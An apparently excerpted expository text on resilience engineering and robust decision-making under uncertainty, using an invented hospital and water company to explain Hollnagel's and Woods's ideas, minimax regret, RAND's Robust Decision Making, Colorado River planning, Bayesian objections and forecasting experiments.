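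The potentials depend on one another. For example, a warning is of little use to a hospital that can't open any beds. Organisations also need them in different proportions. In Hollnagel's comparison, responding matters more than anticipating for a fire brigade, while the two may matter equally for a sales company. The list is best treated as a checklist, since Herrera and colleagues note that Hollnagel reached it by practical reasoning, not from data, and later considered adding the potentials to plan, communicate and adapt.

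### Scoring the potentials

Hollnagel argues in the chapter *RAG* that counting accidents cannot measure resilience, because resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. His alternative, the Resilience Assessment Grid (originally the Resilience Analysis Grid), scores the four potentials. An assessor writes questions about each potential to suit the workplace, staff rate their organisation on each question, and the assessor repeats the exercise later to see what has changed. A worksheet from ARPANSA, Australia's radiation safety regulator, includes questions about how often staff look ahead for threats and opportunities, and what they do when operations deviate from expected performance.

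Suppose Eastholme's staff, on a scale of 1 to 5, give an average of 4 for responding, 4 for monitoring, 3 for learning and 2 for anticipating. Given the low score for anticipating, somebody should probably be working on the possible closure next door. The 4 for responding could be misleading, though. If six managers rate the surge plan at 5 and three night nurses rate it at 2, the average is 4, and anyone who sees only the average will miss the difference between work as imagined and work as done.

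The questions also need a lot of adaptation to each workplace. *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid*, a chapter on hospitals, describes the original questions as high level and abstract, and offers a version that its developers adapted for hospital use. At a nuclear power plant, operators believed that written procedures could handle any anomaly and were reluctant to rely on anything else. According to *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for facilitating safety consciousness of nuclear power plant*, the researchers responded by changing the questionnaire. One version asked about a class of anomalies that could lead to a severe accident. Another put the questions on responding and monitoring mainly to the operators, and those on learning and anticipating to the safety staff who write the procedures.

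These changes were sensible, but they make a score depend on who answers and what the assessor asks. A ward can compare its own scores over time if it keeps the questions the same, but comparing scores between two hospitals, or between a hospital and a power plant, would mean very little. *The application of Resilience Assessment Grid in healthcare*, a review of how hospitals have used the grid, starts by noting that the grid's usefulness remains unclear despite its growing popularity.

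### Limits, surprise and sudden collapse

In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods (2016) examines what happens when a system reaches its limits. He argues that every system can handle only a limited range of events, because its resources are finite, and that conditions keep changing. A system's owners are usually too confident about where that range ends. He uses "surprise" for any event, rare or common, that falls near or beyond the edge of that range and shows that the owners' picture of the system was wrong.

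At that point, a brittle system collapses quickly, while a system with graceful extensibility keeps working by drawing on new resources, relationships and priorities. Eastholme, for example, might postpone operations, ask surgeons to treat emergency patients and turn a recovery room into a ward.

A standard result about queues shows why a collapse can be so sudden. Take one doctor, patients who arrive at random, and consultations that vary a good deal in length (the textbook model assumes an exponential distribution). If $s$ is the average length of a consultation and $\rho$ is the share of the doctor's time that patients take up, the average wait is

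$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

With ten-minute consultations, patients wait an average of 40 minutes when the doctor is busy 80% of the time, 90 minutes at 90% and 190 minutes at 95%. Going from 80% to 85% adds 17 minutes to the average wait, while going from 90% to 95% adds 100. At 100%, the average wait keeps growing without limit. A manager who has only seen the department at 80% would have no reason to expect such steep increases.

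Woods uses "saturation" to mean the point at which a system has used up its ability to respond, and suggests that organisations track how close they are to it. Hiring a second doctor would raise the limit, but it would not change what happens when demand reaches it. Woods also argues that organisations tend to use every improvement to do more, faster, and so end up near the limit again. Average performance improves, but large collapses make up a greater share of the remaining failures.

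Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three ways adaptation breaks down. In one, called decompensation, problems pile up until the system can no longer respond. This is hard to see coming because the system copes well beforehand. Eastholme opens its six beds, then calls in off-duty nurses, then cancels operations. The waiting time looks acceptable after each step, until an ambulance arrives and Eastholme has no steps left.

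Units can also work at cross-purposes, each doing something sensible that makes matters worse for the whole. *Colliding Dilemmas*, by Stephens, Woods and colleagues, describes this in hospitals. One intensive care unit delayed or refused emergency patients until staff had completed the patients' tests or treatment, perhaps because of a rule requiring one nurse per patient. This protected the unit but made things harder for the emergency department, and earlier research had found that critically ill patients do worse when their transfer is late. Another emergency department, also facing delays, moved patients into the corridors of other wards without asking. Some units hid beds by reserving them before they needed them. Such moves are not always harmful, and one study found that patients in ward corridors did no worse. *When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) applies the same idea of miscoordination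 to networks of people and AI agents.

The remaining pattern is continuing to rely on an approach that used to work. Woods's example is the space shuttle *Columbia*. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank on earlier flights without causing a disaster. When a piece struck the wing in January 2003, managers under pressure to stay on schedule discounted the signs of danger, and the shuttle broke up on its return.

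These patterns are easy to find once one knows that a system failed. Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021), in *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, checked Woods's theory against the V250, a high-speed train for the Netherlands and Belgium. The railways had little experience of building such trains, so they made the supplier responsible for design and construction. The contract was meant to pass the risk to the supplier, but it also kept the railways from following the design and testing closely enough to spot problems early. Service began on 9 December 2012. On 17 January 2013, after a series of incidents and after ice caused a train to lose a base plate, the operator withdrew every train.

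Most of the patterns in the theory matched the record. This is weak support, because Moerman and colleagues picked the train as an example of failure, and almost any troubled project would match patterns this broad. A better test would use the theory to predict which of several new trains would get into trouble.

### Design choices

The most obvious way for an engineer or manager to apply the theory is to keep some capacity spare, preferably where several units can use it. One emergency department that Stephens and colleagues studied gave up one of its five treatment areas to hold patients who were waiting for a ward, and the wards agreed to provide the nurses.

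A reserve covers more shortages when it is shared. Suppose each of four wards at Eastholme has a 20% chance of needing one extra bed on a given night, and the hospital can afford two extra beds. If two of the wards own the beds, at least one of the other two will be short on 36% of nights. If all four share them, the hospital will be short on fewer than 3% of nights. This assumes that the wards' needs are unrelated. In a flu epidemic, all four would need beds at once, and sharing would help much less.

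Loose coupling keeps trouble in one part of a system from spreading at once to the rest. Eastholme could buy a simple bedside test for severe infection, so that the laboratory's backlog doesn't delay urgent patients. The test might be less accurate, and staff would have to maintain another machine. Some of the organisations that Dekker and colleagues discuss kept old equipment alongside new, which let them carry on without electricity and kept their operators in practice.

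Changes should also be reversible where possible. A hospital can introduce a new records system one ward at a time and keep the old one running until the new one has worked reliably through a busy month. If something goes wrong, the hospital can return to the old system, as long as somebody still maintains it and remembers how to use it.

Authority should be close to the problem. Researchers from Berkeley studied air traffic control, electricity grids and US Navy aircraft carriers, which could have failed catastrophically many times and had not. Dekker and colleagues report that these organisations were hierarchical in routine work, but that in demanding situations decisions moved to whoever had the relevant knowledge. On this model, Eastholme's night manager can open beds without first telephoning a director. Woods adds that units must be willing to help one another at some cost to themselves,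 or local authority will just lead to more hidden beds. La Porte, one of the Berkeley researchers, cautioned that such features might be necessary but not sufficient. The group chose organisations with good records, so it could not tell how many organisations with bad records shared these features.

Finally, people can practise responding to failures. Eastholme might warn its staff, switch off its records system for an hour on a quiet morning, and discover that the paper forms are in a locked cupboard.

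### Chaos engineering

Software engineers have taken this last idea furthest. Around 2010, while the video company Netflix was moving to rented cloud servers, it built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its servers at random during working hours. Because any server might shut down without warning, its engineers had to design services that did not depend on any one of them. Deliberately injecting faults into running software became known as chaos engineering.

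Resilience engineering works like an experiment. Suppose a national hospital-booking website normally completes 98% of the bookings that people start. The engineers use this figure as their measure of normal service and predict that it will hold if the separate program that sends text-message reminders stops working. They then send 1% of visitors to a version of the site in which reminders fail and compare them with another 1% who get the usual site. The test ends automatically if the completion rate falls below 90%.

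Within minutes the figure drops to 60% and the test stops. The site waits thirty seconds for the reminder program to reply before it confirms a booking, and many people give up. The engineers change the site to confirm the booking at once and send the reminder later, which loosens the coupling between the two. They run the test again, and if it passes they schedule it to repeat, because next month's changes could bring the problem back.

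Engineers run such tests on the live system because a copy never has quite the same traffic or settings. Real users suffer when a prediction is wrong, so engineers start with small tests and make sure they can stop them.

Fault injection finds weaknesses only for faults that somebody thought to inject, and scenario planning is limited in the same way. Woods responds that software firms which "embrace" small failures, and review them without blame, build general skills in spotting anomalies and coordinating a response, even though the next anomaly will probably be different. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that the skills transfer. Fault injection also suits software unusually well because servers are cheap and most interruptions are brief, whereas switching off ventilators at random would endanger patients.

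### Is it vague, and is it new?

Calling a hospital resilient because it coped, or brittle because it didn't, doesn't explain why it coped or failed. Researchers in the field partly acknowledge this problem. *Images Of Resilience*, by Van der Vorm, Van der Beek and colleagues, reports that a Dutch group reviewed the literature in 2010 and 2011 and found mostly descriptive or conceptual papers. In 2025, Herrera and colleagues still wanted firmer evidence on which management measures improve everyday work, and asked whether "resilience" has so many meanings that it will become meaningless. They also noted that the field recommends looking ahead but relies mainly on studies of past events.

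An organisation can avoid this circularity by measuring how close it is to saturation before anything goes wrong. Eastholme could record its spare beds and nurses every hour, along with how quickly it could add more, then check whether patients are harmed more often when these margins are low. This works for familiar kinds of demand. But nobody knows which margin to measure for an unforeseen event, such as a failure of the water supply, when spare beds would be no use.

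Nancy Leveson, who helped to found resilience engineering, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I is a straw man. She says that in forty years of safety engineering she has not seen it in practice, except perhaps in a few of the least sophisticated organisations. Hollnagel says safety analysts assume that designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. Leveson has never met an engineer who believed this, and points out that engineers have a standard phrase, "unknown unknowns", for what they can't foresee. She also finds it odd that Hollnagel spends 200 pages attacking existing methods and then recommends keeping them.

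More seriously, she argues that Safety-II is a step backwards. Industries with many accidents have long relied on workers to cope and blamed them when they did not. She values flexibility but thinks engineers must build it into the whole system. At Eastholme, managers who praised the nurse for her corridor round might take the round as a reason not to hire another nurse. Sidney Dekker, a prominent figure in resilience engineering, has also warned that praise for adaptation can make front-line staff answerable for safety.

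Leveson seems to be right about engineering, but her experience is mainly in aerospace and defence. Hollnagel and colleagues wrote their white paper about hospitals, which had borrowed simple cause-and-effect methods from other industries. Safety-I may describe quite well how a hospital's incident office works, but not at all how aircraft designers work. Both sides also have their own methods to promote. Leveson's "Safety-III" is the systems approach that aerospace and defence engineers have used since the 1950s, with her own extensions. Hollnagel and colleagues class her accident model with those that reason backwards from outcomes to causes. The two sides disagree less about what to build, since shared beds and a night manager with real authority are features of the whole system that no nurse can create alone.

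### Who pays for spare capacity

An empty hospital bed looks like waste in a quiet year. Woods observes that staff who prevent trouble make their work look easy. As a result, the people who cut budgets can't see what they are cutting. Dekker and colleagues want organisations to have the authority and resources to invest more in safety when it seems least affordable.

That leaves open how much to invest. Suppose two staffed spare beds cost Eastholme £400,000 a year and prevent £4 million in harm and disruption in each surge. They are worth the money if surges come more often than once every ten years. The managers don't need a precise forecast, but they must judge whether surges are that frequent, so resilience engineering, like scenario planning, still requires them to judge probabilities.

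They can make the decision easier by choosing capacity that is useful every day, such as nurses who can work on several wards. They should also watch whether the reserve changes how people behave. IRGC (2018), a centre that studies risk governance, lists as a possible drawback of resilience that it may not discourage inappropriate risk-taking. If managers know that Eastholme has extra beds, they may let the ordinary wards run fuller.

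### Failures that cannot be undone

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the basic choice between anticipation and resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Anticipation means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage. Resilience means coping with dangers after they appear, and learning from them. A measles vaccination programme is an example of anticipation, while a hospital's ability to treat an infection that no doctor has seen before is an example of resilience.

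Wildavsky thought societies relied too much on anticipation. He argued that most predicted dangers never arrive, and that money spent guarding against them is not available for the ones that do, whereas knowledge and general resources help with almost any danger. He also defended trial and error, because small mistakes reveal hazards while they are still small. He accepted that anticipation is better when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

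People can learn from a failure only if some of them survive it. If each trial carries an independent 1% chance of a disaster that nobody can recover from, the chance of getting through a hundred trials without one is 37% ($0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$). A run of successful trials before the disaster would give little warning of it.

Whether a failure is reversible depends partly on who has to recover from it. The man who died in the corridor can't recover, but Eastholme can, and it can treat later patients better. Usually some larger system survives a failure and can learn from it. After a war that destroys a country, or a laboratory virus that spreads around the world, very little may be left undamaged. In the cryptography decision, a milder case, an agency with agile systems can replace a broken algorithm quickly but can't recall the messages that a spy has already copied.

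Wildavsky replied that refusing every trial until somebody proves it safe is also dangerous, because a society that did so would give up new medicines and other things that make it safer. Resilience engineers don't propose to rely on recovery alone. Dekker and colleagues quote the psychologist Karl Weick and co-workers, who found that effective organisations pay attention to both preventing and containing errors.

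Engineers can sometimes turn one irreversible step into several reversible ones. Doctors do something similar when they give a new drug to a few volunteers at a low dose before anyone else takes it. This helps only if the small trial would fail in the same way as the full one. Some harms take years to appear, and others appear only at full scale, so a series of safe small trials can create false confidence. With such hazards, people have to decide in advance whether to go ahead, on whatever evidence they have.

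## Choosing a strategy without agreed probabilities

When experts disagree about the odds, a planner can still work out how much the disagreement matters. Suppose Southmere Water, an invented company, supplies a district where technology firms may build data centres, which use water for cooling. Over the next ten years, demand for water will grow either slowly or fast. Southmere can build a small treatment works suited to slow growth (plan A), a large one suited to fast growth (plan B), or the small one on a larger site, expanding it if data-centre connections pass an agreed number (plan C). The costs below are in £ million and include emergency supplies if the company runs short of water. The chance of fast growth is $p$.

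| Plan | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Expected cost | Regret if slow | Regret if fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: build for slow growth | 10 | 100 | 10 + 90p | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| B: build for fast growth | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| C: start small, expand at a signpost | 18 | 50 | 18 + 32p | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Expected cost, like expected utility, is an average weighted by the chance of each future. Plan C is never the cheapest in hindsight, since it costs £8 million more than A if growth is slow and £10 million more than B if growth is fast. But it has the lowest expected cost when the chance of fast growth, $p$, is between about 0.14 and 0.69. The lower limit is where A and C have the same expected cost ($10+90p=18+32p$), and the upper limit is where B and C do ($18+32p=40$). An expert who puts the chance of fast growth at 20% and another who puts it at 60% therefore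 don't need to resolve their disagreement to choose C on expected cost.

Preparing only for the more likely future could cost much more. If fast growth has a 30% chance, a planner who prepares only for slow growth would choose plan A, which costs £37 million on average, compared with £27.6 million for plan C. The forecast is still useful, because weighting each plan's costs by the probabilities of both futures favours plan C.

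Helgeson describes a simplified analysis of Boston's reservoirs that uses the same idea. Researchers worked out which combinations of warming and rainfall would leave the existing reservoirs able to meet demand fully in fewer than 95% of years. Climate scientists would then only have to judge how likely any of those combinations was to occur. One drawback is that those combinations would produce anything from a slightly unreliable supply to a hopeless one.

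### Rules that use no probabilities

For plan $i$ in future $s$, regret is the extra cost over the best plan for that future:

$$\text{regret}(i,s)=\text{cost}(i,s)-\min_k\,\text{cost}(k,s)$$

Under the minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. For Southmere this is plan C, with a largest regret of £10 million.

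*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) points out that people sometimes confuse this rule with maximin, which means choosing the plan with the best worst case. A maximin planner would choose B because it never costs more than £40 million, even though it costs £22 million more than C in the slow future and saves £10 million in the fast one. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine the climate and the economy, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

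Maximin can also lead people to ignore good evidence. Suppose a free study would predict Southmere's growth correctly 95% of the time, whichever future was coming. If the company built A when the study pointed to slow growth and B otherwise, it would pay £11.5 million on average in the slow future and £43 million in the fast one. A maximin planner would ignore the study and build B, because B would cost at most £40 million. Savage made an objection of this kind, and Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, mentions a later argument that minimax regret has the same flaw. In this case, though, a planner using minimax regret would follow the study, because doing so would cut the largest average regret to £3 million.

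Manski also shows that a planner may do better by splitting a decision between options. If Southmere could serve two-thirds of the district under plan B and one-third under plan A, at proportional cost, its largest regret would be £20 million, lower than for either plan alone. Plan C is still better, because it lets the company wait and see.

### When the robust plan is a mistake

Suppose a forecaster with a long and accurate record puts the chance of fast growth at 5%. The expected cost is then £14.5 million for plan A and £19.6 million for plan C, so choosing C wastes £5.1 million on average. A company that made the same choice in twenty districts would expect to overspend by about £100 million. Someone who follows the minimax regret rule would still choose C, because the rule does not use the forecast.

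The forecast has to be trustworthy. If the chance of fast growth is 30% when the forecaster's model is wrong, C costs less on average once the model is more than about 35% likely to be wrong. That much doubt is reasonable when the technology has no precedent, but not when the forecaster has answered hundreds of similar questions well.

A robust choice also depends on which futures planners consider. Suppose Southmere adds a future in which fast growth coincides with a drought in the first few years, before the company has had time to expand. In that future, A costs £400 million, B £150 million and C £390 million. The largest regrets become £250 million for A, £30 million for B and £240 million for C, so a planner who follows the rule now chooses B, even though the first two futures are unchanged.

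The probability of drought does not affect this planner's choice. If slow and fast growth are otherwise equally likely, B is cheaper than C on average only when the probability of drought is above about 2.4%. At one in a thousand, B costs nearly £6 million more on average, but the rule still leads to B. The rule also cannot account for a worse future that nobody mentioned, a weakness it shares with expected cost.

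The list of plans can change the result as well. With two futures again, suppose a data-centre firm offers to pay for most of a very large works if growth is fast. The works would then cost Southmere £5 million in the fast future and £80 million in the slow one. The largest regrets are now 95 for A, 35 for B, 45 for C and 70 for the offer. The planner therefore turns down the offer but switches from C to B because of it. Critics find this irrational. A defender could answer that the offer showed how cheap the fast future might have been, but I doubt many boards would accept this.

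### Robust Decision Making

RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM) is partly an attempt to lengthen these lists and keep revising them. *Decision Support for Wicked Problems* (Lempert, 2021) presents it as predict-then-act in reverse. Analysts start from a proposed plan, use a computer to find where it fails, and then try to improve it.

Southmere would first agree with its regulator and customers on what counts as success, which plans to consider, what is uncertain, and how to model the links between them. Suppose it proposes plan C and counts a regret of more than £20 million as failure. A computer generates 5,000 futures, each with its own growth rate, rainfall, energy price and construction time, and calculates the cost of every plan in every future.

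Plan C fails in 600 of them. Managers can't do much with a list of 600 failures, so an algorithm searches for a short description that fits most of them, a step known as scenario discovery. The description might be growth above 6% a year combined with an early drought, which fits 500 futures, and C might fail in 400 of those. Then 80% of the futures that fit the description are failures, which is called its density, and the description includes 67% of all failures, which is called its coverage. A longer description might improve both figures, but managers would struggle to use one with nine conditions. Southmere's managers get their scenarios from the failures of a particular plan, whereas Northmoor's managers chose theirs by judging which uncertainties mattered most.

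They also learn what to fix. Southmere could order pumps in advance and sign a contract to buy water from a neighbour, which might bring the cost of plan C to £24 million in the slow future, £52 million in the fast future and £170 million in the drought future. Its largest regret would then be £20 million, compared with £30 million for plan B. The changes add £6 million to the cost if growth is slow and save £220 million in the drought. Even if slow growth were the only alternative to drought, they would be worth making if the drought had more than about a 3% chance. The analysts show this trade-off to the managers, then test the revised plan against the futures again to look for new ways it could fail.

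Groves and Lempert tried the method in 2007 on water supply in a coastal region of southern California. Helgeson explains that they compared 24 strategies but concentrated on the one that did best on the state water department's projection of demand. They simulated the years 2000 to 2030 in 500 futures that differed in 16 factors, and counted that strategy as failing in any future where another beat it by more than a set amount.

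The algorithm found a "Soft Landing" scenario, in which the plan provided too much water, and a "Rapid Growth" scenario, in which it provided too little. Just three of the 16 factors defined both scenarios: population growth, how much water people would save without a new programme, and the cost of efficiency measures.

Together the two scenarios covered 75% of the failures. Their densities were only 63% and 61%, however, so the plan did acceptably in more than a third of the futures in each scenario. The sample was also small. The analysts ran 500 combinations of the 16 factors, but there would be 65,536 even if each factor could only be high or low.

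Analysts must also decide how widely each factor can vary and whether some factors move together. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?* uses the example of water users in the Colorado River basin to show how these assumptions can affect which policies look most robust. Generating thousands of futures therefore doesn't remove the need to choose the factors and their ranges.

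Probabilities can come back in at the end. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022), a philosophical assessment of RDM, describes a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert asked how governments should speed up the use of low-carbon energy. They tested a carbon tax, a technology subsidy and a combination of the two in a model under 1,611 sets of assumptions. They then drew a map whose axes were the probability of high damage from climate change and the probability that the market for new technology would depart from the textbook model, for example because each buyer makes the technology cheaper for the next. The combination did better than the tax alone when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers who disagree about the probabilities can each find their own position on the map, just as Southmere's experts can each find their own $p$.

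### Plans with triggers

Southmere's plan C is an adaptive plan, like Northmoor's delayed power lines, because its signpost and response are fixed in advance. Helgeson gives a fuller example from Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport, where researchers sketched how managers could add protections to a plan for a new runway and terminal. A new runway will certainly make more noise, so the managers would pay for insulation from the start. KLM might move its hub to Paris, so they would attract other carriers as a hedge. They would also set triggers for changes that may come later. For example, if emissions from aircraft using the airport rose by more than 10%, they would raise landing fees for the more polluting planes.

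Plan C costs £50 million in the fast future if Southmere notices the growth in time. If Southmere missed the signpost, it would be no better prepared than under plan A and might pay £100 million. With even odds of fast growth, C is cheaper than B on average only if the chance of missing the signpost is below 24%.

### The Colorado River

The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the large dams on the Colorado River, has used RDM for difficult decisions about the river, which supplies nearly 40 million people. In a study finished in 2012, the Bureau and the seven states that share the water tested the river's current management in 23,508 futures. Each future combined a projection of river flow with one of six levels of demand and one of two ways of operating the reservoirs.

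Scenario discovery identified when the states on the lower river would be in trouble. This happened when the long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

The Bureau then simulated four packages of measures such as desalination, water reuse and conservation. Each year a simulated manager checked the levels of the two largest reservoirs, Lake Mead and Lake Powell, and the flow over the previous five years. If these fell below set triggers, the manager started the next measure on the list. In futures with a declining supply, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package that put more weight on the environment was less expensive, at $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion a year, but let the lake run critically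 low more often.

In a 2015 follow-up, Bloom compared adaptive plans with fixed ones. Keeping the current system led to high regret when the river ran low, as did building everything when it ran high. The adaptive plans were more balanced, but they still spent too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, partly because past flows are a poor predictor of future ones. Bloom also calculated that if the chance of a severe decline is about 30%, none of the packages is likely to be enough. The states could therefore still disagree about a probability, though a much simpler one than a full forecast of the river.

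The rules for operating the reservoirs expire at the end of 2026, and the Bureau of Reclamation used a related method to compare possible replacements. Its analysts asked how well each option would meet its goals across a broad range of flows, and in which flows it would probably fail (Bureau of Reclamation, *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty*, 2026). The Bureau expected a drier river but saw no scientific consensus on how likely any given flow was. McNeece's *Civil Servants Arrange Buffet for #ColoradoRiver Negotiators* (2026) reports that the draft covered 1,200 futures and ran to 1,600 pages.

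Despite all this modelling, the seven states still had no deal when the draft came out in January 2026. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* (2026) reported complaints that the cuts were too small for some of the futures and that the flow estimates did not allow for future scarcity. In its final analysis, the Bureau of Reclamation accepted that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs. Its analysts had usefully identified the conditions in which every option could fail, but the states still had to decide who would go without water.

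On 21 August 2026 the Interior Department (2026), the Bureau's parent department, adopted a ten-year framework with a broad operating range and detailed guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only. This leaves room to adapt, but without agreement now on what will trigger the later rules, it may just postpone the hardest decisions.

### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians hold that a rational person gives every uncertain event a probability, updates it as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best expected result. They object, as critics of intuitive logics do, that anyone who spends money is already making a judgement about probability. By choosing C, Southmere acts as if the chance of fast growth were between 14% and 69%, and Bayesians would have it state that range so that others can check it against the evidence. The philosopher John Broome, whom Mogensen and Thorstad quote, accepts that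 the evidence on climate change doesn't settle the probabilities, but advises policymakers to "do your best with probabilities and values".

Defenders of RDM worry that the best plan for a best guess may be terrible if the guess is wrong. Suppose Southmere's best guess is a 10% chance of fast growth. Plan A then beats C by £2.2 million on average, but if the chance is really 50%, A costs £21 million more than C. A careful Bayesian would answer that the 10% should already include any doubts about the model, so someone who thinks the figure might well be 50% should not be saying 10%. The worry is therefore about people who write down a best guess and forget how unsure they were, which is a serious practical problem but not a flaw in Bayesian theory.

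Even if every choice implies a probability, that probability may be inaccurate. Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms chooses as if they were maximising expected utility. As Manski notes, the probabilities in this theorem are constructed from the person's choices and need not match anything in the world. A company could satisfy these axioms while acting as if fast growth had a 90% chance when the evidence pointed to 10%.

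#### Ranges of probability

Some philosophers reply that when evidence is incomplete, a person should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. This works well when the whole range leads to the same decision. If the evidence supports anything from 20% to 60%, Southmere should choose C whichever figure in that range it uses.

If the range runs from 5% to 50%, A is the best plan at the low end and C is best everywhere else, so the company needs a further rule. It could accept any plan that is best for at least one probability in the range, but then A would qualify because of a few low values. No plan qualifies if the company requires one that is best for every value. Mogensen and Thorstad object that both rules give a few of the probabilities too much influence, and that people who favour robustness seem to want a plan that does well on *most* of them.

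C is cheapest for 55% of the values of $p$ between 0 and 1, B for 31% and A for 14%. But counting the values this way treats each as equally likely, which amounts to assuming a 50% chance of fast growth. Savage pointed out that, in general, uncertainty about a probability averages out to a single probability. A planner who wants to avoid using a single number, but thinks $p$ is equally likely to be 5% or 30%, should still act as if it were 17.5%.

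Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a solution. If the evidence supports a range of probabilities, and no figure within it is the correct one, then measuring how much of the range favours a plan is not the same as giving each figure a chance of being correct. They aren't sure this works, and they see a harder problem when analysts count futures instead of probabilities, as RDM users usually do. Exactly one future will happen, so a planner who prefers the plan that succeeds in most of the 5,000 futures seems to be treating them as equally likely. I think they are right, but an analyst can avoid the problem by using the futures only to find out how a plan fails, without counting successes.

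Counting how often each plan comes first has another problem, which Mogensen and Thorstad compare to vote-splitting in elections. Suppose Southmere adds a slight variation on plan C that costs £17 million in the slow future and £51.5 million in the fast one. The two versions split C's share of the range of probabilities into 29% and 27%, so B leads with 31%. Counting how often each plan is good enough avoids this, because both versions can pass. Mogensen and Thorstad see vote-splitting as a reason to look for satisfactory plans instead of the best one. The result depends, however, on what counts as good enough. If Southmere accepts any expected cost up to £35 million, C passes for 53% of the probabilities and B for none. With a limit of £45 million, B passes for all of them and C for 84%.

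#### Disagreement between parties

The objection is weaker when several people must decide together. Bayesian theory defines consistency for one person but doesn't specify whose probabilities a group should use. Suppose Southmere's finance director puts the chance of fast growth at 5% and its chief engineer puts it at 80%. The director prefers A and the engineer prefers B. By the director's figures, C costs £5.1 million more than A on average, while B costs £25.5 million more. By the engineer's, C costs £3.6 million more than B, and A costs £42 million more. They can settle on C without either changing their estimate. A Bayesian could average their figures and also arrive at C, but would first have to persuade both of them that a simple average was fair.

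Lempert extends this to disagreements about values, using the example of an invented town that must decide how much development to allow beside a clean lake. He finds good policies for each of three worldviews, checks how people who hold the other two would judge each policy, and then searches for compromises that all three groups could accept.

Such a compromise may not exist. If plan C had cost £35 million in the slow future and £90 million in the fast one, neither the director nor the engineer would have had much reason to accept it. *Defining Robustness, Vulnerabilities, and Consequential Scenarios*, a study of water users in the Colorado basin, found that robustness varied greatly between users and with how each user defined an acceptable shortage. A plan can therefore be robust for a city but not for the farms upstream, and the states cannot determine by calculation whose shortage matters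 more.

#### Errors in the model

Every probability in a calculation also depends on a model that may be wrong. Several dozen groups run climate models with different structures, and past data have not shown which is best. Researchers usually combine the results into one projection, partly because an average of models tends to be more accurate than the models are on average. But Manski points out that this advantage can follow from algebra alone. If two models predict warming of 2 and 4 degrees and the truth is 5, both are too low. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, which average 5, while the squared error of their average prediction, 3 degrees, is 4.

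Manski and two colleagues therefore proposed treating every credible model as possibly correct and choosing climate policy by minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this approach to 100 combinations of published model components. It uses expected values for the uncertain numbers within each model and minimax regret across the models. As the title indicates, the robust policy cuts emissions faster.

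This mixture seems sensible because it uses probabilities where researchers have some basis for them. A Bayesian could still give each of the 100 models a weight. The weights would be partly arbitrary, but so is the choice of models. That choice matters under minimax regret because a single extreme model can determine the policy, as the drought did for Southmere. Neither method protects against an error that all the models share.

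Manski accepts that when no plan is at least as good as the others in every future, nobody can prove that one of them is optimal, only that the choice is reasonable. RDM's developers say that empirical testing is needed to find out whether it leads to better decisions in practice. Mogensen and Thorstad note that the method is too new for anyone to have seen the long-run results of the policies it was built for. Existing studies look mainly at how people use such tools and what they think of them.

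## Experiments on forecast accuracy and confidence

Scenario planning's effect on beliefs is easier to test than its effect on long-term decisions. Researchers can randomly assign people to scenario work and score their forecasts, but they can't rerun ten years of decisions about the Colorado River with a different planning method. Scoring forecasts is a fair test because many scenario planners promise to reduce overconfidence, and overconfident people are wrong more often than they expect.

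### The Brier score

The Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the possible outcomes, where $f_k$ is the forecast for outcome $k$ and $o_k$ is the result (1 or 0):

$$B=\sum_k (f_k-o_k)^2$$

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who says an event is 90% likely. If it happens, the score is $(0.9-1)^2+(0.1-0)^2=0.02$. If it doesn't, the score is $(0.9-0)^2+(0.1-1)^2=1.62$. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. On a yes-or-no question, somebody who says 50% scores 0.5 whatever happens. (Some researchers count only one of the two squared terms, which halves every figure.)

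Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely expects to score 0.42 by saying 70%, 0.50 by saying 50% and 0.60 by saying 100%.

A good score takes two skills, calibration and resolution. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say 30% every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. A method that made people less sure of everything might therefore improve their calibration but make their forecasts less useful.

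### Forty-five minutes of training

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a forecasting tournament among five university teams. Mellers and colleagues ran the winning team. As an experiment within their entry, they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups in the first year. Three groups took scenario training, three took probability training and three took none. In each set of three, members of one group worked alone, members of another worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, and members of the third worked in online teams of up to 25.

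The volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office as Italy's prime minister before January 2012. They could revise their probabilities until a question closed.

Each training module took about 45 minutes. The scenario module taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that it also covered drivers, assumptions, and best and worst cases. The probability module taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average estimates from polls, models and experts, and watch for overconfidence.

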